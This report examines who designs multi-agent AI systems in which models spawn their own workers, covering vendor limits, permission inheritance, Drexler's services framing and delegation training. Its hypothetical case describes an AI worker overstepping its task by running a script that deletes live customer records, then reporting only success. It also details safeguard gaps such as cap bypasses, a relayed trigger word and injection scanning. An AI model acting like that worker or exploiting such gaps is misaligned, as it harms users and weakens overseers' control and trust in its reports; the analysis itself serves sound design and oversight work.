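# Who designs an AI system that spawns its own workers: the developer who sets the permissions or the model that uses them?

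## What is a spawning permission, and why ask who designed the result?

A spawning permission is a setting that lets an AI agent create other AI agents while it works. The person who configures the agent turns the permission on and sets limits, such as how many layers of agents may exist and which tools they may use. The agent then creates helpers within those limits and writes the instructions for each one. The resulting system depends on both the person's settings and the model's choices. If the system causes harm, or if a law depends on what its maker intended, someone has to decide who designed it.

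### Models, agents and workers

The central component is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, a model only produces text and cannot open a file or query a database. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies that ability. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. One tool might read files, and another might run commands in a shell, the text interface through which programmers operate a computer. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps, calling a tool, reading the result and continuing from there.

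One model can run as many separate copies, or instances, at once. Each instance has its own context window, the text it can take into account, and has no access to another instance's window unless something passes the contents along. The root agent is the agent that receives the user's request. If it has a tool that starts new instances, it can hand parts of the job to them as its subagents, or workers.

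Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page in the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, gives the usual reason for using a worker. Some side tasks would flood the main conversation with search results and logs that nobody will look at again, so the worker does the task in its own context and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives examples from building a new feature, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins or finding the shared function that formats dates. Neither job needs the project's full history, and every extra file in the main session slows the agent's responses and raises the cost.

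In this report, the developer, or builder, is whoever assembles and configures the system. The model maker is whoever trained the model, including how it tends to delegate. One company may fill both roles. The depth limit is the number of layers of workers allowed below the root agent, and the concurrency limit is the number of workers that may be active at once. The composition is the set of workers in one run, with their tasks, tools and connections. A model "chooses" a worker when its output determines which worker is created, which does not imply that the model has a mind.

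### One spawn, step by step

Suppose an agent is reviewing a change to a program and needs to find every place where the program uses a certain function. The model makes a tool call that names the spawning tool and contains a delegation prompt, which is the instruction for the new worker. The instruction might be to list the files that call the function, with line numbers.

The call may also name a type of worker. In Claude Code, a developer can define types in advance, each in its own file. According to Anthropic, the file's location determines who can use the worker, and the settings at the top of the file determine what the worker can do. If the call names no type, the harness supplies a built-in general-purpose worker. Anthropic says the model can spawn this worker even if the developer has defined none, so a developer who leaves the spawning tool on can end up with workers they never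 described.

Before starting a worker, the harness checks whether the agent is already at the lowest permitted layer and whether it already has the maximum number of active workers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, enforces the layer limit in advance by giving the spawning tool only to agents above the lowest layer. A separate cap limits the number of active workers under each agent. These checks compare numbers and don't assess the delegation prompt, so a reckless prompt passes as easily as a sensible one.

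If the call passes, the harness starts a new worker instance whose context contains little more than its standing instructions, its tools and the delegation prompt. The worker usually doesn't have the conversation between the user and the root agent, so a warning the user gave at the start reaches the worker only if the spawning agent repeats it.

The worker then does its job and sends the parent agent a report, without the steps behind it. In Claude Code, the parent by default keeps working and receives the report in a later turn, but it waits if its next action depends on the answer. The software developer Simon Willison describes a simple example from work on his weblog. His agent sent out a worker to learn how the site computes the differences between versions of a chapter, and paused. The worker's response named the function and the line numbers, which was all the parent needed to begin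 editing. If the depth limit allows another layer, the worker can also spawn a worker of its own, with a delegation prompt that neither the user nor the root agent has seen.

### A hypothetical case: the deleted customer records

Engineers at an online shop build a coding agent by connecting an outside company's model to a harness they set up themselves. They switch on the spawning permission with a depth limit of two, and they give the workers in both layers tools to read and write files and run shell commands. An engineer then asks the agent to review a change to the code that removes closed customer accounts.

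The root agent spawns two workers, one to look for security faults and one to look for logic errors. The logic worker finds that the new code may also remove accounts that are merely inactive. It spawns a second-layer worker and instructs it, in the delegation prompt, only to verify the finding. The new worker finds a test script in the project that executes the removal code, and runs it. That machine is set up to use the live database, not a practice copy. The finding was correct, and the code deletes the records of several thousand customers who had not closed their accounts. The worker then reports that it has confirmed the finding.

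No person chose that worker or its task. The company's engineers chose the depth limit and the tools, and they left the live database within reach of the machine. The engineer who typed the request wanted a review, which normally changes nothing. The model maker, without knowing that this company existed, trained a model that tends to hand verification to a fresh worker. The logic worker wrote a short prompt without a warning about the database, as a busy human colleague might have done. The run stayed within the two-layer limit, and the workers used only tools that the engineers had granted.

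### Drexler on agents by choice and agents by accident

The question of whether people build agents or agents arise unplanned is older than these products. Drexler (2019) took it up in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, rather than as the single powerful agent with its own goals that much earlier writing had pictured. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text, and the client may be a person or another program. If services come to cover every task, including developing new services, then the whole collection has general intelligence, although no single service needs to. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. Large services use smaller ones, and some services coordinate the rest. A coordinating service is the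 closest thing in the report to a root agent with workers.

In the preface, Drexler calls agency "optional". The agents he discusses are one class of product that the services can make, and they are made deliberately, because somebody wants one. Drexler saw little practical reason to want the riskiest kind, a general agent that modifies itself, because services could do the same work with more opportunities for people to inspect and correct it. But he thought people would probably build such an agent unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted it to exist.

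Drexler also allows for agents that nobody sets out to make. He grants that others have argued persuasively that development tends towards rational, mind-like systems, "whether by design or inadvertent emergence", but replies that this tendency covers far less than the whole range of highly capable systems. He treats the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour as a real concern when services are combined, because stable components can together implement fully general mechanisms, and some configurations may behave in ways their developers did not foresee. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine and familiar to researchers from experience. He proposes that developers learn which architectures produce surprises and avoid them, with help from research on the conditions under which agent-like behaviour appears.

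He adds that no clear line separates agents from non-agents. This is in tension with the claim that agency is optional, because a developer can decline to build an agent only if they can tell when a collection of services has become one.

Drexler separates developing a service from using it. A development process builds a stable product for a specific purpose, which allows extensive testing before release. With a spawning permission, some of the building happens during use. In the database case, the model maker may have tested the model at length, and the company may have tested the root agent, but the worker that ran the script was created that morning for a task nobody had tested it on. Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task tends to make it safer, provided that the objective penalises unintended effects on people as well as resource use. "Verify this finding" is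 about as bounded as a task can be, but the delegation prompt did not penalise side effects, and the worker caused one in order to meet its objective.

The main objection to the 2019 report is that it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many purposes. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years later, raises this objection (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services). It argues that the report left the impression that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though it allows that Drexler may not have meant this. The objection weakens the report as a forecast and also changes the question of who designs a service. If every service needs its own training run, somebody decides to train it and has a purpose in mind. With a general model, a paragraph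 of instructions is enough to produce a new specialist, and another model can write that paragraph.

Drexler accepted a good deal of this in his 2023 restatement for language models, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had shown that a single technology could translate, summarise, converse and write code. He did not think this refuted the services model, because developers still fit general models to particular roles through further training and prompts. But he now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He also thought his earlier argument that such agents would be needlessly complex had been weakened "significantly (but not decisively)". He observed that a language model can play a system with a modest goal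 or one with plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. Where models write prompts for other models, this applies at every layer.

The restatement was right about one feature of current products. Drexler expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, which fairly describes a root agent. He also expected such arrangements to be easier to monitor and correct than a single general agent. The database case gives a reason to doubt this, at least where builders do nothing further. Each agent passes a summary upwards, and the summary that reached the logic worker described the finding accurately but did not mention the records.

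Neither half of Drexler's contrast fits this case well. The company wanted an agent with workers, but it did not plan this particular worker and could not have named it in advance. Drexler was asking whether a system becomes an agent at all. A builder who grants a spawning permission has already settled that question deliberately, but has left open which agents there will be and what each will do.

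### Two answers and what depends on them

One answer is that the engineers assembled the system by granting the permission. They knew that workers would appear, gave them their tools and set the number of layers. On this view, a worker in the second layer is as much a part of what they built as the root agent is. The opposing answer is that the model assembled the system at runtime. The engineers made an agent and a set of limits, but the specific workers and their tasks came from the model's output during a single run.

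Who designed the system affects duties of design, rules about intent, and liability, and the answer may differ among them because they concern different things. Under the duty to design with care, a builder who assembled the system has to consider the whole range of workers that the permission allows. In the database case, that means working out before release what a worker with a shell could reach. If the model composed the system, the builder is responsible for the settings, but more of the responsibility for how workers receive their tasks shifts to the model maker, whose training produced the model's tendency to delegate.

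Rules about intent raise a different difficulty. Many consequences under the EU AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Liability for crimes and some civil wrongs depends on what the defendant knew or wanted. The company clearly intended code review, but it is much less clear that switching on a permission shows an intention about everything workers might do during a review, or about any of it.

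The customers have lost their records and will look for someone to pay. The model cannot, since it owns nothing and the law does not treat it as a person. They could turn to the company, the model maker or, in other versions of the case, a separate firm that supplied the harness. If a court found that the composition was the model's doing and that none of these parties was at fault, the customers could bear the loss.

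## What do limits on depth, tools and budget settle, and what do they leave open?

The engineers in the database case allowed two layers of workers and gave both layers tools for files and the shell. Depending on the product, developers in 2026 can also cap how many workers are active at once or how many a run creates in total, restrict the types of worker an agent may create, and stop a worker after a set time or number of steps. These controls determine how large the system can grow and what it can access, but they have much less effect on which system the model assembles within those limits.

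### Default limits in current products

Vendors change these values often, so each row of the table below is dated. Claude Code has two rows because its model can create workers either by calling the spawning tool once for each worker or by writing a script, known as a dynamic workflow, that creates many of them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* lists separate limits for the scripts. OpenAI's guide to its Responses API, which developers' programs use to send requests to its models, describes a beta feature that lets a model create workers while it handles a request. The row for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes from OpenAI's *Subagents*, and the last row comes from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. The "user" in the table is whoever installs and configures the product, who is often the builder.

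| Product and date | Layers of workers | Active at once | Total created | Who can change the values | Vendor's reason |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code subagents (Anthropic), November 2026 | 3 | 20 | No limit | User, through an environment variable or settings file | Depth: prevent runaway trees. Concurrency: stop one message from starting unlimited workers |
| Claude Code workflows (Anthropic), October 2026 | None listed | 16, or fewer on a machine with few processors | 1,000 per run | User: concurrency, from 1 to 256. Administrator: workflows on or off. Vendor: the total | Concurrency: limit the load on the user's machine. Total: prevent runaway loops |
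| Responses API, beta (OpenAI), November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit | Developer, in each request, with no fixed upper bound | Recommended for most workloads |
| Codex (OpenAI), June 2026 | 1 | 6 | None listed | User, in a configuration file | Deeper nesting can multiply cost, delay and load |
| OpenClaw, September 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent, 8 overall | None listed | User: 1 to 5 layers, 1 to 20 active workers per agent | Stop one agent from creating workers without bound |

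Every vendor sets default limits, but only some also set a maximum. OpenClaw allows at most five layers and 20 active workers under one agent, so adding a sixth layer would require changing the program itself. Anthropic lists no setting that raises its limit of 1,000 total agents per workflow. Other vendors let developers override the default. The Responses API, for example, lets them set the concurrency limit as high as they like.

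The Codex row is out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had renamed the limit on active workers and dropped the depth limit from its list of settings. It had also stopped stating a default number of active workers, and Codex now chooses the number if the user does not. A builder who had relied on the one-layer default in June could no longer assume that it held.

A cap on active workers does little to limit the total. Suppose a Claude Code session keeps 20 workers running, each finishes in three minutes, and the model replaces each one immediately. The session then runs 400 workers in an hour without exceeding the cap. Of the five sets of defaults, only the one for workflows caps the total. The vendors also count active workers differently. OpenAI counts them across the whole tree in the Responses API, whereas OpenClaw limits active workers to five under each agent and eight across all agents.

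Vendors mostly justify these limits as ways to avoid too many workers, too much spending, or too much load on one computer. OpenAI comes closest to a concern about how workers are arranged when it warns Codex users that capping open threads does not remove the "cost and predictability risks" of deeper nesting. None of the reasons concerns what an individual worker does. A limit meant to protect a computer or a budget will keep a system from running too many workers, but it won't prevent one of them from deleting customer records.

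### Hard limits, advice and exceptions

A limit is hard when the harness blocks a call no matter what the model writes. Claude Code's depth limit is hard because, as in OpenClaw, a worker in the lowest permitted layer has no spawning tool and has to do the job itself. The concurrency limit is hard too. If 20 workers are running, a call to create another fails. The error message also includes an instruction not to retry, which the model can ignore.

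When Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a workflow script, the harness sends it a guideline for the number of agents, which works only if Claude follows it. The usual default is "medium", meaning fewer than 10, but a user can choose "small" (fewer than 5), "large" (fewer than 50) or no guideline. Anthropic calls the guideline "advice, not a cap", and a request that needs a different scale overrides it. A workflow can therefore exceed the medium guideline a hundredfold before the hard limit of 1,000 agents in total stops it. Claude Code displays a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or seems likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which vendors measure text), but the run continues.

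OpenAI offers similar advice. In the Responses API, a developer can add a message about when to create workers, and one of OpenAI's examples tells the model not to create any unless the user explicitly asks. Since the API has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of workers, such a message is one of the few ways to influence how much the model delegates. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that Codex followed a similar rule and created workers only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI also let Codex delegate when instruction files in the project called for it, and someone other than the user may have written those files.

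Some hard limits have exceptions. Ultracode is a Claude Code setting that makes the model plan a workflow for each substantial task without being asked. While it is on, the harness does not enforce the limit of 20 on workers that the model creates with the spawning tool, and it hides the warning about large workflows. Anthropic reasons that a user who turns ultracode on has already opted in to large runs. No managed setting blocks ultracode alone, so an organisation that wants the limit of 20 to hold in every session has to switch off workflows for everyone.

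The limit of 20 also has a gap that does not depend on ultracode. When the model resumes a finished worker, that worker takes up a place without any check on how many are running. Anthropic acknowledges that this can push the count past the limit.

A developer can run Claude Code's main session as a named agent and list the types of worker it may create. The harness then rejects any call for another type. But Claude Code ignores the same list in a worker's definition, an exception that a developer could easily miss. That worker can create types that aren't on the list, as long as the depth limit allows another layer. To stop a worker from creating others, the developer has to leave the spawning tool out of its definition or explicitly deny it. Even when Claude Code enforces the list, it fixes only which types of worker are available, with their standing instructions and tools. The model still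 decides how many of each to create and writes their tasks.

Budgets on time and effort mix hard and soft limits. A Claude Code worker's definition can set a maximum number of turns, and the harness stops the worker at that limit, but the model can resume it. OpenClaw's sample configuration stops a worker after 900 seconds, and a value of zero removes the timeout. On a subscription, all workers draw on the same usage allowance as the main conversation. If a workflow in an interactive session exhausts the allowance, it can pause and continue automatically after the reset. A budget determines when work stops and gives some protection against loops, but it gives little against mistakes that take few steps, such as the one script the worker ran to delete the customer records.

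### What a worker inherits from its parent

Tools and permissions control what each worker can do, and a worker usually gets them from its parent unless someone arranges otherwise. A Claude Code worker starts with the tools of the main conversation, including its connections to outside services. The harness removes a few tools from almost every worker, including the one for asking the user questions, so a worker that receives a vague instruction cannot ask the user directly to clarify it. Most workers run in the background with a shorter list of built-in tools, which still includes the shell, file editing and web access.

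A worker's definition can narrow its set of tools further by listing those it may use or those it may not. If the definition has neither list, the worker keeps every tool available to workers. The built-in general-purpose worker has this full set, while the built-in worker for exploring code lacks the tools that write and edit files.

Tool lists are coarse, however. One of Anthropic's sample definitions gives a research worker the shell and three tools for reading and searching. Anthropic describes this worker as unable to edit or write files, but a shell command can write a file unless another rule blocks it. Another sample closes part of this gap with a script that blocks any shell command containing a word such as DELETE or UPDATE. That script might not have saved the customer records in the database case, because the worker ran a test file, and a command that runs a test file need not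 contain any of those words.

A definition can also give a worker access that its parent lacks. The developer can connect a worker to an outside service that the main conversation cannot use, which keeps the descriptions of that service's tools out of the main context. So a builder who checks only the root agent's tools may miss some of what the system can reach.

The permission mode, which determines which actions need a person's approval, follows different rules. A Claude Code worker inherits the main conversation's mode unless its definition sets another, but the main conversation's mode often overrides that definition. If the user has chosen to accept file edits automatically, to let a classifier review actions, or to skip permission prompts, every worker runs in that mode. For example, if a builder defines a worker to ask before each edit, it stops asking when the user switches the session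 to accept edits automatically. The override can also make a worker safer, because a worker stays in the read-only planning mode when the main conversation is in it.

If a background worker requests permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the approval also covers the main conversation and the other workers. A model cannot grant such approval itself. In Claude Code, the model can decide what a worker should attempt, but no message from one agent counts as the user's approval of another agent's action or changes a worker's permission settings.

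Codex passes on the sandbox, which restricts what a program can access on the computer, to each new worker. It also applies the user's current approval choices, even if the worker's own file sets different defaults. The Responses API gives every agent in the tree all the tools in the request, so a developer cannot use the request's tool list to give a worker fewer tools than the root agent.

When OpenClaw creates a worker, it copies the rules that apply to whoever made the request. Later changes to those rules may not reach a worker that is already running, but changes to OpenClaw's wider restrictions do. A builder can take a tool away from one worker but cannot yet give it a fully separate set of login credentials, as OpenClaw makes a shared set available to every agent as a fallback.

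### How Claude Code's default depth changed in 2026

Claude Code's default changed three times in just over six weeks. Until June 2026, a worker could not create workers of its own. *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party guide from Claude Fast, describes that rule as absolute. Anthropic's changelog dates the first change to 10 June, when workers became able to create others, down to five layers. In its digest of that release, Anthropic (2026) said the cap was there "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

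In July Anthropic began to restrain delegation, partly by changing the model's behaviour and partly by setting hard limits. A release on 7 July made agents less likely to hand their entire task to another worker. On 17 July the company capped the total at 200 workers per session, to stop what it called runaway delegation loops. Two days later it changed Claude's instructions. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), they now told Claude not to create workers unless the user asked for them, and not to treat a request for thoroughness as a reason to create several.

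On 21 July, Anthropic changed the depth again by turning nesting off by default, and introduced the cap of 20 active workers. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) classed the loss of nesting as a breaking change, meaning that setups that relied on nesting could stop working. On 24 July, Anthropic set the default to three layers, where it remained in November. The changelog gives no reason for either July change to the depth.

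Anthropic removed the cap on the total number of workers on 7 August, after three weeks. Its *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) explains that long-running sessions would no longer be blocked from starting new workers. The limits on depth and concurrency stayed.

An engineer who kept Claude Code up to date and never changed the depth setting would have had one layer of workers in May, five in mid-June, one on 21 July and three from 24 July, even if the project and instructions stayed the same. The depth limit on a given day would reflect the vendor's latest release, and it may not reflect any decision by the builder. A vendor's default therefore helps determine the composition of every run in which the builder leaves it alone. In the database case, by contrast, the company's engineers chose two layers themselves.

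### How many systems fit inside the limits

A simplified calculation shows how much a depth limit settles. Suppose each agent may create at most five workers over its lifetime, and all workers are identical. No product in the table works exactly this way.

The largest tree with one layer has 5 workers. In a second layer, each of those five can create five more, which adds 25 for a total of 30. A third layer adds 125 for a total of 155. In general, the largest tree with *d* layers has 5 + 5² + … + 5^*d* workers.

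The number of possible shapes grows much faster. Two runs have the same shape if their trees match when we ignore the workers' names and the order in which they were created. Let T(*d*) be the number of possible shapes beneath an agent with *d* more layers available. An agent with no layers available cannot create workers, so the only possible shape is an empty one and T(0) = 1. With one layer available, the agent can have zero to five workers, so T(1) = 6.

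With two layers, picture the agent as having five places to fill. Each place either stays empty or holds a worker, and that worker has one of the six one-layer shapes beneath it. That makes seven options for each place, and the order of the places does not matter. There are C(11, 5) = 462 ways to fill them, where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *n*. The same reasoning gives a rule for every depth:

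T(*d*) = C(T(*d* − 1) + 5, 5)

For three layers the rule gives C(467, 5), which is 181,164,656,828.

| Layers allowed | Largest number of workers | Possible shapes |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 462 |
| 3 | 155 | about 181 billion |

Lowering the depth limit from three layers to two cuts the number of possible shapes by a factor of about 390 million, to 462. That would still be a lot for a team to test one by one. The run in the database case had one of these shapes, with two workers under the root agent and a third worker under one of them.

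The number of possible shapes doesn't measure risk, because most of the 181 billion would probably never occur and many would do much the same work. The count is also too low in one respect, because it treats all workers as identical. If each worker can be one of two types, such as a reader or a writer, the number of one-layer systems rises from 6 to 21, and the number of two-layer systems from 462 to 1,533,939.

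The limits in actual products are also looser than the one in the example. OpenClaw's cap of five counts only active workers, so an agent can create a sixth as soon as one of the first five finishes. Its default settings put no fixed limit on the total an agent can create. Claude Code allows three layers and has no separate limit on the number of workers under each agent. The total of 1,000 makes the number of possible workflow trees finite, but still far too large for anyone to examine every tree.

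A builder can establish some facts about every possible arrangement of workers without examining each one. If no worker has a tool or credential that reaches the live database, no number or arrangement of workers can delete the records, regardless of depth. The depth limit gives no such assurance, and it mattered much less for preventing this harm than the connection to the database did. If the company had allowed only one layer, the logic worker would have had to verify its own finding, and it could have run the same test script from the same shell on the same machine.

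Even the tightest limits on size leave the worker's task open. Suppose the company had allowed one layer and at most one worker over the whole run. Only two shapes would then have been possible, the agent alone or the agent with one worker. But the model would still have written the worker's delegation prompt, and it could have asked for a list of files or a test of the removal code.

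## What does the model decide once it is running?

The engineers in the database case chose the tools and the number of layers before the run began, and the model decided the rest, including having a third worker run the test script. In current products, the model makes most decisions of this kind unless the developer or the user steps in.

### Seven decisions during a run

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that direct other models, describes a new worker by four things that the directing model specifies: its role, the model that runs it, its tools, and its prompt or other local context. The directing model also has to decide whether to delegate at all, how many workers to create and what to do with their reports. The table lists the main decisions in the order they usually arise and shows who normally makes each one in Claude Code.

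| Decision | Who normally makes it | What the developer can do | What the user can do |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Whether to delegate | The model | Withhold the spawning tool, or describe when to use each type of worker | Ask for a worker, or select one by name |
| How many workers to create | The model | Cap the number active at once | Ask for a number |
| Which type to use | The model | Define types and block others | Select one by name |
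| Which model runs the worker | The harness, by default the parent's model | Name a model in the worker's definition, or force one model on nearly all workers | Ask for a smaller model |
| What to tell the worker | The model | Write standing instructions | Say what the prompt should include |
| Whether the worker creates others | The worker itself | Set the depth limit, or withhold the tool | Ask for or against it |
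| How to combine the results | The parent agent | Supply a script that combines them | Say what the answer should contain |

According to Anthropic, Claude decides whether to delegate based on the user's request, the descriptions of the available worker types and the current context. A developer can encourage delegation by writing "use proactively" in a description, but defining too many types makes automatic delegation less reliable. Anthropic also writes that Claude Code often creates workers on its own, although in July it instructed Claude to wait for a request. How readily Claude delegates therefore depends partly on Anthropic's current instructions.

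When a user names a worker in ordinary language, Claude still decides whether to run it. Selecting the worker with an @ sign makes Claude run it for one task, but Claude still receives the user's message and writes the worker's prompt. Claude may also have written the worker's definition. In Anthropic's introductory example, the user describes a read-only code reviewer, Claude writes the file that defines it, and the user checks the result.

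In Claude Code, if Claude names a model when it creates a worker, that choice overrides the model in the developer's definition. If neither Claude nor the definition names a model, the harness uses a general setting or, if there is none, the parent's model. A worker to which the developer assigned a cheap model can therefore run on a more expensive one. The developer can prevent this with a setting that forces one model on nearly all workers. In OpenAI's Responses API, every worker uses the model named in the request, so this decision does not arise.

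The model has the most freedom in writing the delegation prompt, but workers rarely receive only that prompt. Most Claude Code workers also load the project's instruction files, though the built-in workers for exploring and planning do not. If the shop's harness had worked this way, a warning about the live database in such a file would have reached the third worker even though the logic worker left it out of the prompt. A fork, a worker that starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation, would have received any warning given there.

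In the Responses API, the spawning agent decides how much of its own context to pass on. The developer may find it hard to check what the worker was sent. OpenAI's sample output shows the new worker's name and how much context it received, but the message itself and later messages between agents are encrypted. A developer who stores this output can see which agent created which but can't read the delegation prompts. In a Claude Code workflow, the user can open any worker and read its full prompt.

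Anthropic's example of a good use for nesting is a reviewer that creates a verifier for each finding. The logic worker in the database case created one for its only finding. A developer who had read the manual could have expected a verifier of some kind, but could not have learned from it that this one would run a test script on a machine connected to live data.

Models may be worst at the last decision, how to combine the reports. Gao and colleagues had a language model score how well ten directing models divided tasks, assigned them and combined the results. Scores for combining were consistently the lowest. A user who reads only the final answer sees the workers' results only as the directing model combined them.

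### Who holds the plan

Anthropic compares arrangements of agents in Claude Code by "who holds the plan". With ordinary workers, Claude decides turn by turn what to create next. In an agent team, where several sessions work side by side, a lead agent does so. In a workflow, a script determines what runs next. A user can later reuse the whole orchestration of a workflow, but only the definition of an ordinary worker.

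OpenAI calls its arrangement in the Responses API "model-directed coordination". The root agent creates workers, sends them information, waits for them and writes the final answer, so the developer's program does not have to coordinate them. A developer can still describe the workers they want in the request. One of OpenAI's examples asks for three agents to review a code change, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. But the model's arrangement may differ between runs, and OpenAI recommends a single agent to developers who require a "fixed, deterministic execution graph", meaning the same steps in the same order every time.

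A third-party guide for developers who control OpenAI's Codex from the Elixir programming language describes the same division. Settings fix the limits, and the developer's program can find the workers, read their output and wait for them. The developer can influence whether the model delegates, how many workers it creates and which type it uses only through prompts, because "delegation remains a model decision inside the turn".

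The guide's sample program tells Codex to create one worker and no others, and sets the concurrency limit at two. After the run, the program retrieves the list of workers and stops with an error unless the list has exactly one entry. This check would catch a second worker, but only after that worker had done its job.

### Dynamic workflows, where the model writes the script

In a dynamic workflow, Claude decides how to use its workers before any of them start. It writes a short JavaScript program that specifies which workers to create, in what order, and what to do with their answers. Claude Code then runs the program in the background. The program cannot read files or run commands itself, so the workers do all of that. Intermediate results stay in the program, and only the final result reaches Claude's context.

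Anthropic publishes a small example that looks for web pages and services missing a login check. In this project, the code that handles incoming requests is in a folder of route files. The script works as follows:

1. It creates one worker and asks it to list every file of the right kind in the folder. The script requires the answer in a fixed format, a list of file names.
2. It goes through that list and creates one worker for each file. Each gets the same one-sentence prompt, to audit the file for missing authentication checks, with the file's name filled in.
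3. It collects the audits, drops any empty entries left by workers that failed or that the user stopped, and returns the rest.

If the folder holds 12 files and the first worker finds them all, the run has 13 workers. Claude wrote the rule "one worker per file" without knowing that number, and the user who asked for the audit may not have known it either. The number depends on how many files the first worker lists, and any file it overlooks goes unaudited. If an auditing worker fails, the returned list has no entry for its file, and a user who reads only the result could mistake the gap for a clean audit.

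A script lets people inspect the plan before it runs. Claude Code can show the planned phases and let the user start, cancel or read the script. In manual mode, it asks before every run unless the user has turned this off for a saved workflow. In auto mode, it asks only at the first launch, and with ultracode on it does not ask at all. It also never asks when a program starts the session. A user who reads the audit script can see the outline of every prompt but not how many workers will receive one.

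The user can save a script and run it again as a command, or edit it first. A user who does this has adopted the model's plan, much as an engineer adopts a colleague's code. Claude Code blocks the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that relaunching an interrupted run repeats the same calls. The workers' answers can still differ, and in the audit example, a different list of files would lead the same script to create a different set of workers.

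Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a much larger case. Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust code has to make explicit. The next used hundreds of agents in parallel to translate the files, with two reviewers for each file. A loop then repaired the code until the build and tests ran cleanly. The work took eleven days from the first commit to the merge and produced about 750,000 lines of Rust, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests.

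Anthropic wrote that Sumner used the workflows for the translation, and also that the workflows handled all of it. Its account doesn't make clear whether Sumner or Claude decided to assign two reviewers to each file. That hardly matters for a finished project, but someone investigating a failed one would want the saved scripts and the prompts that led to them.

### Whose words count as the user's

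Claude Code tracks where text came from because some permissions depend on it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode is the default for people on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans who work in a terminal or the VS Code editor. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from deleting a stored resource that Claude did not create in the session, unless the user has named that resource. This rule works only if the classifier can distinguish the user's words from other text.

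When a workflow script passes a prompt to a worker, Claude Code marks the prompt as text that the script computed, so the classifier that reviews the worker's actions does not treat it as a request from the user. If Claude writes a script that tells a worker to delete a database, that instruction does not count as the user's permission.

Similar rules apply to the text a worker sends back. Its report arrives under a header with a notice that any instructions or claims of approval in the report are the worker's own words and carry no authority from the user. If the worker ran in the background, Claude Code marks the message as an automated event. Claude Code also scans the report before delivering it, since the worker may have read web pages or files that contain instructions aimed at the main conversation. If a passage imitates Claude Code's own messages, the scan inserts a backslash so that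 the passage reads as ordinary text. The scan removes nothing and does not judge whether the content is malicious.

The classifier enforces limits that the user states in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", for example, the classifier blocks Claude from uploading changes until the user lifts the limit in a later message. Claude cannot lift the limit by deciding that the reason for it has passed. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a formal rule instead.

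In Claude Code, the word "ultracode" in a prompt starts a workflow. Before version 2.1.210, this happened even when another service relayed a comment containing the word from a proposed code change, so a stranger's comment could set off a large run. Now the word works only in a prompt that a person types.

These rules might not have saved the customer records, because running a test file is an ordinary step in a code review. The classifier never receives the output of earlier commands, so it could also have lacked the information that this machine used live data. Separating the user's words from the model's stops the model from inventing the user's consent, but it gives little protection when nobody realises consent is needed.

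### Instructions that the developer cannot remove

The model maker influences these decisions through training and through instructions that accompany each run. For example, when a developer turns on multi-agent mode in the Responses API, OpenAI adds its own message for the root agent and for every worker, and it publishes the text. Developers can add their own instructions but cannot edit or delete OpenAI's.

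The message tells the root agent that it leads a team and can create workers, which can create their own. It describes all the agents as "equally intelligent and capable" and tells them they share the same tools. It also gives the number of places available, which is four by default, including the root agent.

A developer who wants only one layer of workers can write an instruction against nesting, but each worker's instructions will still include OpenAI's statement that it may create others. This API has no fixed depth limit, so the outcome depends on how the model reconciles the developer's instruction with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI has written part of the instructions for every worker in such runs, whatever the developer's product is for.

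### Training a model to delegate

Training shapes the model's decisions earlier, and its influence is harder for a developer to see. The most detailed public account of this training comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, published in May 2026, surveys research and industrial systems. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system in the survey whose maker explicitly discloses training the directing model by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. The survey uses OpenAI's material on Codex only as evidence of how the product is arranged.

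*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a method that gives the model tools for creating workers and assigning tasks to them. Training changes only the directing model. The workers are fixed copies from an earlier stage of training, and the directing model treats their answers as information from outside. The team froze the workers because the final result is little evidence of who deserves credit for it. The answer can be correct even when some workers failed, or wrong even when most did well.

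The score for each attempt has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

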